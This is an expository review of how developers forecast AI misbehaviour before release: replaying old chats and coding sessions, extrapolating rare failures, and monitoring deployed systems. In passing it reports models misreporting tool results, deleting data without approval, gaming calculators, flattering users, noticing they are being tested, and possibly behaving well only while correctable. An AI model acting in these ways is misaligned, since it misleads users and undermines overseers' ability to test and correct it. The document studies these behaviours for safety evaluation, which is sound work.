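Only the developer has recent conversations with a model, so outside auditors need a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models misbehaved more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

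Those are good results for requests that were two to three years old, but the average hides large differences. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) separated out six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agent-like work, such as misreporting tool results or promising to continue a task in the background. Prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled work with tools. The old profile was thus a reasonable guide to the uses of chatbots that have continued, but a poor guide to newer ones.

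In one exception, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though the people who wrote those chats had used models without this behaviour.

A model's written reasoning helps a grader judge whether a false claim was deliberate, but outside auditors usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

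### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools act on files and systems that have since changed. A coding agent may edit files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't restore everything to its earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

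OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To help the model produce realistic results, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, the ability to run commands in that copy, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

A language model judge then had to pick the real continuation of each session from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the model had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. The 49.5% figure may overstate how realistic the imitation was, because the researchers had refined it over eight rounds against judges of this kind. In OpenAI's later work with GPT-5.6 Sol, the corresponding figure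 was 42%.

That later work also gave some evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than its predecessor. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on use of the old model.

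OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The counts are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Simulated tools may have made the replay easier to recognise as a test, or Astra may mention possible tests more often. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement. Unexpressed suspicion might, but it could bias the result in either direction, because, as OpenAI points out, a model may act carelessly when it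 wrongly believes that it is in a toy environment.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A replay can count only the failures that occur in it. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. A service that answers a billion messages a day would produce about a hundred such failures in that time.

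*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures before any has appeared. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability shows how close the model came to failing, even when a single reply shows no failure. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies, or calculate it for a particular harmful answer from the probabilities that the model gives to each word.

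Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. It indicates how dangerous the worst of n requests is likely to be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n it often follows the rule

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. The researchers fit the rule to the ten riskiest requests in a test and then apply it to much larger numbers.

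Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in ten thousand. These are 10^(−6) and 10^(−4), so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, Q(10,000) is about 0.2% and Q(100,000) about 1.7%. A thousand requests would probably produce no visible failure, but one could forecast from them that 100,000 requests will include one to which the model gives a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

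Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. This is a wide margin, but the 3/N rule is less informative. After 900 clean tests, it gives an upper bound of one failure in 300, which is compatible with anything from no failures to 300 in the next 90,000 requests.

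The extrapolation assumes that the test requests and the later requests come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, because a single prompt generated all the requests for each substance. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers adapt and that users put models to new uses. A new kind of request can include dangerous cases that the ten riskiest old requests provide no information about.

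A small sample can also miss an existing kind of request. If one request in 10,000 comes from a particularly dangerous class, a test of 900 requests has about a 9% chance of including any, while 90,000 requests would include about nine on average. A forecast based on the test could then be far too low even if use hasn't changed. Extrapolation helps when later requests outnumber the test requests but otherwise resemble them.

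### What past users did not ask

Each conversation in a replay ends with one new reply, so the user never reacts to it. In real use, a reply that agrees too readily with a user's suspicions about a neighbour may lead to a more extreme next message. The old model also wrote the earlier replies, so in the tenth exchange the candidate continues from nine replies that it did not write. This resembles testing a driving program on an expert's recordings.

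Williams and colleagues simulated several exchanges in preliminary experiments and found that doing so did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for chats, but an agent's mistakes can build up over more steps.

Users' other reactions take longer. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from 12 to 26 March 2026, the second and third weeks after its release, so the error of up to 2.5 times from changed conversations reflects only what users had changed by then. People may take months to trust the model enough to delegate more to it, so a forecast that was accurate in March could be wrong by September even if the model stayed the same.

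Old conversations are also a poor record of tasks that the old model could not do. Someone who believed that it could not prepare a tax return would not have asked it to, and someone who tried may have given up after the first bad answer. In that case, the record would contain the opening request but none of the later steps, such as choosing deductions or submitting the form. A replay would test a more capable model only on the beginning of a task that it might now be able to finish.

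## Whether tests can cover inputs nobody has foreseen

A replay of past conversations contains only what people have already asked. Testers can add requests of their own, but only those they think of. For all other inputs, they have to infer how the system will behave from how it behaved in the tests, and that inference needs an assumption that cannot come from the test results.

### Two systems with the same test results

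Suppose a company tests two support models on 3,000 refund requests, all in English, and both handle every request correctly. The first model applies the refund rules in any language, but the second approves every request written in Portuguese. Their results are identical, so a procedure based only on the results must accept both or reject both, even if the company adds another million English requests.

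The company can tell the models apart by testing in Portuguese, if it thinks of doing so. Otherwise it needs a reason to believe that language makes no difference to how the model applies the rules. Any set of tests has this limit, because one can always describe a system that passes all of them and fails on every other input. Any guarantee about untested inputs therefore requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones.

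Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that if two accounts match on everything observed and differ only in their hidden causes, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. Choosing the simpler account doesn't show that it is true.

The 3/N rule still holds despite this argument because it already includes such an assumption, that the tests are a random sample of use. If 2% of customers wrote in Portuguese, a random sample of 3,000 requests would include about 60 of theirs, and the second model would fail immediately. Random sampling can therefore expose faults that no tester imagined if they affect more than about one request in a thousand, but not faults that affect only requests people will start to make next year.

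### An impossibility theorem

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) made the argument precise for machine learning in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their setup, a learning program receives examples with the right answers from one distribution, called the source, and examples without answers from a second, called the target. It must then classify target examples as 0 or 1, and it looks for a good classifier within a limited class, such as all rules that split a line at one point.

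Researchers had proposed three assumptions that might make this possible:

- The inputs are similar. Any region on which two classifiers in the class disagree has nearly the same probability in the source and the target.
- Some classifier in the class makes few errors on both source and target.
- The right answer for a given input is the same in both, which is known as covariate shift.

The first two assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the third cannot replace either of them. If a learner can rely only on the third assumption and one of the others, then no matter what method it uses or how many examples it has, there is a case in which it has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the target inputs wrong.

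The proof uses two sets of right answers that the learner cannot tell apart. All the source examples are odd-numbered points, where the right answer is 0. All the target examples are even-numbered points, where the right answer is either always 0 or always 1. Both possibilities fit everything the learner has seen. Any prediction for an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the learner's error rates on the target in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point occurs in both source and target, so no point's right answer changes between them.

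A tester has the same problem. A finished system that answers 0 everywhere gets perfect test results on the odd points in both cases, although it makes no errors in the first case and is always wrong on the target in the second.

The odd and even points count as similar here because the classifiers split the row at a single point. Two of them disagree only on a continuous stretch, and any long stretch contains about as many odd points as even ones. Total variation distance compares the distributions on every possible set of points, including the set of all odd ones, so it is 1, the maximum. Lecture slides by Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, give a bound that uses this stricter measure. The error on the target is at most the sum of the lowest achievable error on the source, an allowance for sampling, the average change in the right answers, and the total variation distance. If the answers stay the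 same and the distance is 0.02, the last two terms add at most two percentage points. At a distance of 1, the bound is useless. For a language model, the distance is always close to 1 if every exact wording counts as a separate input, so a useful bound again depends on grouping prompts into broader classes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. It also applies only when the learner has no correct answers for target inputs. In the example, the answer for a single even point would distinguish the two cases, but realistic problems require more. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of these can be target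 examples without answers, which are often easy to collect, but nobody can collect them if the new inputs are unforeseen.

### Training that leaves behaviour open

The two cases in the proof are artificial, but ordinary training also produces systems that behave the same on the tests but differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

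One example is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D a day, so only that difference can be worked out from early case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows by 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 4.5% at the peak of the second. A forecaster who fits the model by computer will get one answer or the other depending on where the search starts.

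D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same method, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The lower average reflects a weakness that all 50 classifiers shared, while the wider spread is the sign of underspecification. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images did not clearly indicate how accurate it would be on the pixelated ones.

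In one study, ten models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more from one another in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. A hospital choosing among them by their standard test results could not have known which would suit a new camera.

Large models trained on more data have not removed the problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of read audiobooks to adapt six versions of a speech-recognition system built on a language model, each with a different random seed. The versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. With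 a decoder four times as large and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Using 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's influence on the differences in error rates between demographic groups.

The training of language models themselves seems more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small models and found them highly consistent, with a few outliers. But *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained from different seeds come to agree more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Tests made up of common inputs would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

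### Goals that coincide in training

An agent's goal can be underspecified. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so no test on levels of that kind could have shown which of the two the agent had learned.

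Counting how often the agent got the coin would also have been misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, which looks like partial success. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the agent's path, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

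In a second game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in the training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

More varied training can fix the problem, and sometimes a small change is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was sufficient. The mazes needed more variety. The goal was a piece of cheese that could be anywhere within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as its guide until that region was quite large. Later work, such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), has looked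 for training methods that prevent the problem. But the fix in CoinRun depended on someone realising that the coin's position mattered, and when an input is unforeseen, nobody yet knows which feature to vary.

### Fine-tuned models that generalise predictably

Recent research on emergent misalignment in language models gives more reason for optimism. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. A developer who tested only the narrow subject would miss the misbehavior.

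Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. They found that the rates in two fields follow a simple relationship. To see it, one converts each rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two positions then lie close to a straight line:

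position in the new field = α + β × position in the training field

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to about 31% of questions in the other field, and a model that gives them to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 54% in the other field. In the experiments, different models lay close to the same line for each pair of fields, and changes to common training settings mostly moved a model along that line.

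The researchers tested this by fitting the line to four models and using it to predict the fifth. The median R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. These forecasts are useful, with exceptions. For one pair of fields, the slope β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. The slope also depended on which layers the developer trained. For medical advice and do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three.

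Mukherjee and colleagues had to measure unsafe advice in both fields before they could draw the line. Their method can therefore predict a new model's behavior only in fields where other models have already been tested.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) comes closer to covering untested inputs. It uses the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far a prompt lies from the fine-tuning data. In all twelve settings, prompts closer to the data tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A developer who received new kinds of requests could use this distance to decide which to test first, without knowing the right answers. However, the developer must already have the requests to measure them, and a correlation across many prompts does not guarantee how the model will answer any one of them.

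The evidence is mixed on whether training determines these side effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere, which counts against wide underspecification in that case. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that only 2 of 12 open models showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour can differ substantially in which kinds they show, so even an accurate forecast of the rate would leave the kinds uncertain.

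### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Testers cannot say how a system will handle a kind of demand they have never seen, but while the operational profile stays the same, they can estimate how often such demands will arrive. The method is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If K₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among N demands, then

chance that the next demand is of an unseen kind ≈ K₁/N

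This is because exactly K₁ of the N demands are of a kind that occurs only once among them, and each of those would have been new if it had arrived last. If the demands are independent and the profile is fixed, their order does not matter, so the probability that the next demand is new is about K₁/N.

Suppose a company sorts 10,000 customer requests and finds 40 kinds that occur once and 15 that occur twice. The chance that the next request is of an unseen kind is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The standard error of this estimate is roughly √(K₁ + 2K₂)/N, or 0.08 percentage points, where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of kinds that occur once and twice, and N is the number of requests. Untested kinds add their whole share of use to the bound on the failure probability, so the company can't expect tests alone to support a claim of a failure probability much below 0.4%, even if it tests every kind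 it has seen.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the company looks further ahead. If the next batch is t times as large as the first, the expected number of new kinds in it is

tK₁ − t²K₂ + t³K₃ − …

For 1,000 more requests, t is 0.1 and the sum is 4 − 0.15 + 0.008, or about 3.9 new kinds. For 100,000 more requests, t is 10 and the sum begins 400 − 1,500 + 8,000. The terms now grow in size, and adding or removing one kind in K₃ would change the result by 1,000. Statisticians can reduce this instability by giving less weight to the later terms, but Orlitsky and colleagues showed in 2016 that the largest t for which reliable prediction is possible grows only with the logarithm of N. Increasing the first batch from 10,000 requests to 100 million would only double this largest t.

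The method also relies on someone to choose sensible categories and recognise a new kind of input when it arrives. Recognising one automatically is difficult. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) notes that most image classifiers assign a picture of something unfamiliar to one of the classes they know. Their confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap, so a rise in the share of unfamiliar pictures is hard to detect from the scores.

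### Many rare surprises

Philip Koopman, the self-driving expert who commented on Waymo's power-cut failure, has pointed out that surprises can be rare individually but common when taken together. Two systems with the same overall rate of surprises can then respond very differently to testing and repair. Suppose one faces ten kinds of surprise and the other 10,000, and engineers fix every kind they meet in a million demands:

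| | Ten kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that a demand is a surprise | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Kinds met in a million demands | 10 | about 950 |
| Chance of a surprise after the repairs | close to 0 | 0.09% |

The second team fixes 95 times as many problems but lowers the rate of surprises by only a tenth. As with the rare faults Adams found in IBM's software, the number of repairs is a poor measure of improvement.

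The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two systems. In the first, each kind of surprise occurs about a hundred times in the million demands, so K₁ is almost certainly zero. In the second, about 905 kinds occur exactly once, which gives the correct estimate of 0.09%. Engineers can therefore learn that many surprises remain, but not what they are.

### When the system causes the change

It is a poor assumption that an agent's operational profile will stay fixed, because a more capable successor will encounter situations that tests of today's agent did not sample.

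One can argue from this that adequate testing is impossible. To list the situations the successor will face, the tester would have to predict its actions, which will sometimes include solutions that neither the tester nor the old agent would have thought of. A tester who could predict them all would need to be at least as capable as the successor, just as someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion.

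This argument is right about exact predictions, but testers often don't need them. Someone who can't predict the champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Similarly, a tester may only need to know that the agent will never reach the payment system, which depends on its permissions as much as its choices. The tester can also run the successor itself in a test environment and see what it does. The tester then doesn't have to forecast its actions, but does have to assume that the environment responds as the real world would. That assumption is reasonable for testing whether a program compiles, but much weaker for testing how customers, competitors and other agents will react to abilities they have never encountered.

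### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also change what it predicts. If a developer announces that its new agent will fail on 6% of tasks, users may give it easier work, and it will fail less often. In separate works from 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon, showed that a correct forecast can exist even when publishing it affects the outcome.

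Let x be the announced failure rate and R(x) the rate that results from the announcement. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. Because both rates lie between 0 and 100%, R(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 100%. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, then R(x) − x must equal zero for at least one x, and that forecast is correct.

Suppose R(x) = 6% − x/2 over the range that matters. A forecast of 6% leads to a rate of 3%, and a forecast of 2% leads to 5%. A forecast of 4% leads to 4%, so it is correct.

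Continuity fails when people act on a cut-off. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of tasks with a certain feature and on 1% without it, and the company will withdraw the feature if the forecast is above 3%. Any forecast above 3% then leads to a failure rate of 1%, and any other forecast leads to a rate of 5%, so no forecast can be correct. The hospital alarm had the same problem because staff treated every patient above a fixed risk. Safety rules often use cut-offs because a release either goes ahead or does not.

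Even when a correct forecast exists, the proof does not show how to find it. To calculate it, the developer has to know R, which depends on how people will react to a system they have not used yet. Without knowing R, the developer could announce a forecast, observe the result and announce that as the next forecast. Like the bank's repeated retraining, this can settle, but not if people react too strongly. If R(x) = 10% − 1.5x, for example, the correct forecast is still 4%, but starting from 3% gives 5.5%, then 1.75%, then about 7.4%, each further from 4% than the last. The procedure also requires releasing the system repeatedly while the forecasts are wrong.

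A correct forecast can describe a bad outcome, as when the bank accurately predicted a 10% default rate and its prediction caused most of the defaults. The 1954 result shows only that a forecast can, in principle, be correct even when it affects the outcome it predicts. It doesn't show that a tester could work out what a more capable agent and its users will do.

### Situations where failure is irreversible

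After most of the failures described so far, someone could repair the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are concerned with AI systems powerful enough that a failure could not be undone. They hold that nobody can test the step from situations where failure is recoverable to situations where it is not.

This position is a case of the two-systems argument. All the tests take place while people can still correct the system, but its most important use takes place when they can't. A system that behaves well in both conditions would have the same test record as one that behaves well only while people can correct it. Sampling from current use doesn't help, because current use includes no situations in which people can't correct the system. Unlike the company that forgot to test in Portuguese, the developer can't fill the gap with a few more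 tests, because a true test of such a situation would carry the risk it was meant to rule out.

In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, treated generalisation as an empirical science for systems that are not trying to mislead their testers. Researchers can study how such a system's behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, make predictions, and check them where mistakes are harmless. They would then apply what they had learned to situations they could not safely test. This last step has no direct test, but on this view it need not be a guess, since engineers in other fields also rely on tested regularities outside the conditions in which they measured them.

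The work on fine-tuning is a modest start on such a science. Mukherjee and colleagues could predict the rate of unsafe advice in one field from its rate in another, which is more than the two-systems argument alone would suggest. But the regularity they found had exceptions and shifted when they trained different layers. It also connects fields such as medicine and home repair, where researchers could measure the answers on both sides. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view can reply that a change from recoverable to irreversible situations may matter in ways that a change of subject does not. More experiments could make Carlsmith's approach more convincing by showing that regularities hold over larger and more varied shifts, including shifts in how capable the system is, but they could not include the final shift to irreversible situations.

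Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has worked on settings where single errors are tolerable. In such a setting, a developer does not need to foresee every input. Suppose a new kind of refund request appears every week, and the model gets five of them wrong before staff notice, mark the right answers and retrain it. At €20 per mistake, each new kind of request costs €100, and the company can decide whether the service is worth that. The marked requests come from the new distribution, so the model now has correct answers from the target distribution, which the learner in the impossibility theorem lacked.

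This approach works only if staff notice errors in time, new kinds of error appear more slowly than staff can correct them, and no single error is catastrophic. With 10,000 rare surprises, staff would be making corrections for years, though each one might take little work. If one mistaken command destroyed the only copy of a hospital's records, correcting the system afterward would not restore them.

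Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to systems that don't meet Christiano's condition, so both positions can be right about different systems. Whether a system meets the condition depends largely on what it is allowed to do. A support model that can only propose refunds for a person to approve may meet it, but the same model may not if it has authority over the company's bank account.

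## Restricting and monitoring use when the inputs are uncertain

A developer who can't predict the inputs can still limit which ones reach the system, start with few users, and watch for failures. These measures reduce the need to predict the inputs, but each still relies on assumptions about them.

### Restricting the conditions of use

Companies that build self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car may drive, such as certain streets, types of road and weather. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this domain as part of any safety claim. Results from one set of roads and weather support a conclusion about those conditions, and a wider conclusion needs more evidence.

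Suppose snow affects 2% of the trips customers request, and nobody has tested the car in snow. These trips add 2 percentage points to the bound on the failure probability. If the car refuses trips in snow and recognises snow 95% of the time, the addition falls to 0.1 percentage points. The company then has to test how well the car recognises snow and what it does when snow begins halfway through a trip. Stopping is not always safe, as the robotaxis that stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights showed.

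The mix of conditions can still change within the domain, for example during a rainy season. As Zhao points out, a reliability claim therefore also needs the probability of each permitted scenario.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to confine than a self-driving car, because a car can check its location against a map and topics have no such boundaries. A company that wants its assistant to answer only billing questions needs a filter to recognise them, and the filter is usually another AI model that also makes mistakes. If 20% of requests are about something else and the filter misses 5% of those, 1% of all requests are off-topic and still reach the assistant. That share can grow as users learn which wordings get through. Strict limits also remove much of a general assistant's value, which comes from accepting almost any task.

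Simple numerical limits are easier to enforce. Microsoft's cap of five turns per Bing session kept conversations within a length that its engineers understood better. For agents, developers can restrict permissions. An agent that reads web pages may encounter any text, but it can't lose money directly if it can't send payments. Restricting permissions limits the harm from a failure even if the failure rate is unknown. Developers need to test these limits too, because people can be wrong about what an agent can reach, as Anthropic was about the internet connection in its cybersecurity exercises.

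### Extending use in steps

A company can also start with a small number of users and expand only while the system operates safely. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft, which may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime but only about a thousand test flights before certification. The test flights can't justify confidence in the aircraft's whole lifetime, but they may justify confidence in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Six safe months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

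Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, put this common practice into mathematical form. A simplified calculation shows how the argument works. Let p be an assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has no faults. If it has faults, it fails with an unknown probability q per demand. After r demands without a failure, the chance of n more without a failure is

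[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

The assessor doesn't know q and therefore uses the value that gives the lowest result. As in Bishop's bound for a single fault, that value is neither so large that a failure would probably have occurred already nor so small that one is unlikely soon. If p is 90%, the results are:

| Length of the next period, compared with all operation so far | Lowest chance that it passes without a failure |
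|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| The same | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

The risk therefore depends on how fast the fleet expands. If the fleet stays the same size, the eleventh month involves a tenth as much driving as the first ten combined, and the risk of a failure in that month is at most 0.4%. If the fleet doubles every month, each month involves about as much driving as all earlier months combined, so the limit stays at 2.6% however long the safe record becomes. The first step has no earlier record, so its limit is the assessor's initial doubt of 10%.

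The formula uses the same q for the past and the future, so it applies only if the next step resembles the earlier ones. If a fleet moves from a dry city to a snowy one, its record contains no evidence about faults that only snow reveals. The limit on the risk then returns to 10%, if the assessor's initial confidence of 90% also covered snow.

Expansion alone can also make the assumption false. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's larger fleet sent more requests for help than the remote staff could answer.

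Evidence from one domain can support a limited claim about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which adverse scenarios, such as difficult weather or traffic, make up 14% of driving in the old domain and 9% in the new one. This gives the assessor some reason to believe the new domain is no harder. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, the assessor's confidence in the car is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it to about 89.9%. More driving in the old domain adds very little after that, because the result also depends on how confident the assessor was in the car and in the comparison between the domains.

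### Watching inputs and watching failures

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on American defence systems, describes even realistic testing before deployment as at best a snapshot, because the tests use only a few prototypes for a short time. The report recommends tracking performance in the field.

A developer can track a system's inputs or its failures. Tracking inputs is quick because nobody has to work out the correct answers first. If the share of a support model's requests that are in Portuguese rises from the usual 3% to 15%, the developer can see this on the same day. But tracking inputs doesn't show whether the change is harmful, and it may be harmless or even helpful. It also misses cases where the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, such as when a company shortens its refund period.

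Monitoring failures measures the harm directly and covers both kinds of change, but it works only after someone has suffered or at least discovered a failure. It also requires a person or a program to decide which answers were wrong.

### Testing for a rise in failures

A developer who checks the failure rate repeatedly will eventually see an alarming result by chance. If each weekly check uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows continuous checking:

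1. Before release, the developer measures the failure rate on a labelled sample and computes an upper confidence bound, U.
2. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase that would be acceptable.
3. After release, whenever the right answer to a case becomes known, the developer updates a lower confidence bound, L, on the failure rate in use.
4. The developer raises an alarm if L exceeds U + ε.

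Suppose U is 2.5% and ε is 1 percentage point. The alarm sounds when the data show, at the chosen confidence, that the failure rate in use is above 3.5%. A change in the inputs that leaves the failure rate below 3.5% sets off the alarm only by chance.

Unlike an ordinary lower bound, this one holds at all times simultaneously. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two bounds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even after years of daily checks. The failure rate may drift in any way, because the method requires only that the cases are independent and that the loss from a single error has an upper limit.

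The basic test for drifting data tracks the average failure rate since release, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose a model fails on 2% of its first 10,000 cases and on 6% after that. The average takes about 6,000 more cases to reach 3.5%, and the alarm would come later still because the lower bound on the average must also pass 3.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point. This responds faster to such changes, but it guarantees only a long average time between false alarms, and the computing work grows with the square of the number of cases.

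A monitor also takes longer to detect changes that do less damage. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a related method, that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

### Adapting to harmless changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, which compares each new error with earlier ones. The monitor records how far the model's prediction was from the right answer and computes the share of cases with errors at least as large. If nothing has changed, this share, called a p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means the model is making unusually large errors.

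The method measures the evidence of change by how much money an imaginary gambler would have after starting with one euro and repeatedly betting that the next p-value will be small. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 euros is at most 1%. If the alarm is set at 100 euros, fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger it by turning one euro into 111. In the full method, the gambler also bets on large p-values, so an unexplained improvement can trigger an alarm too.

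A second monitor watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, the first monitor gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs, much as a tester reweights results for a new profile. Together, the two monitors suggest a cause:

| Monitor of inputs | Monitor of errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild change in the inputs |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too different for reweighting to work |
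| No change | Alarm | Change in the right answers |

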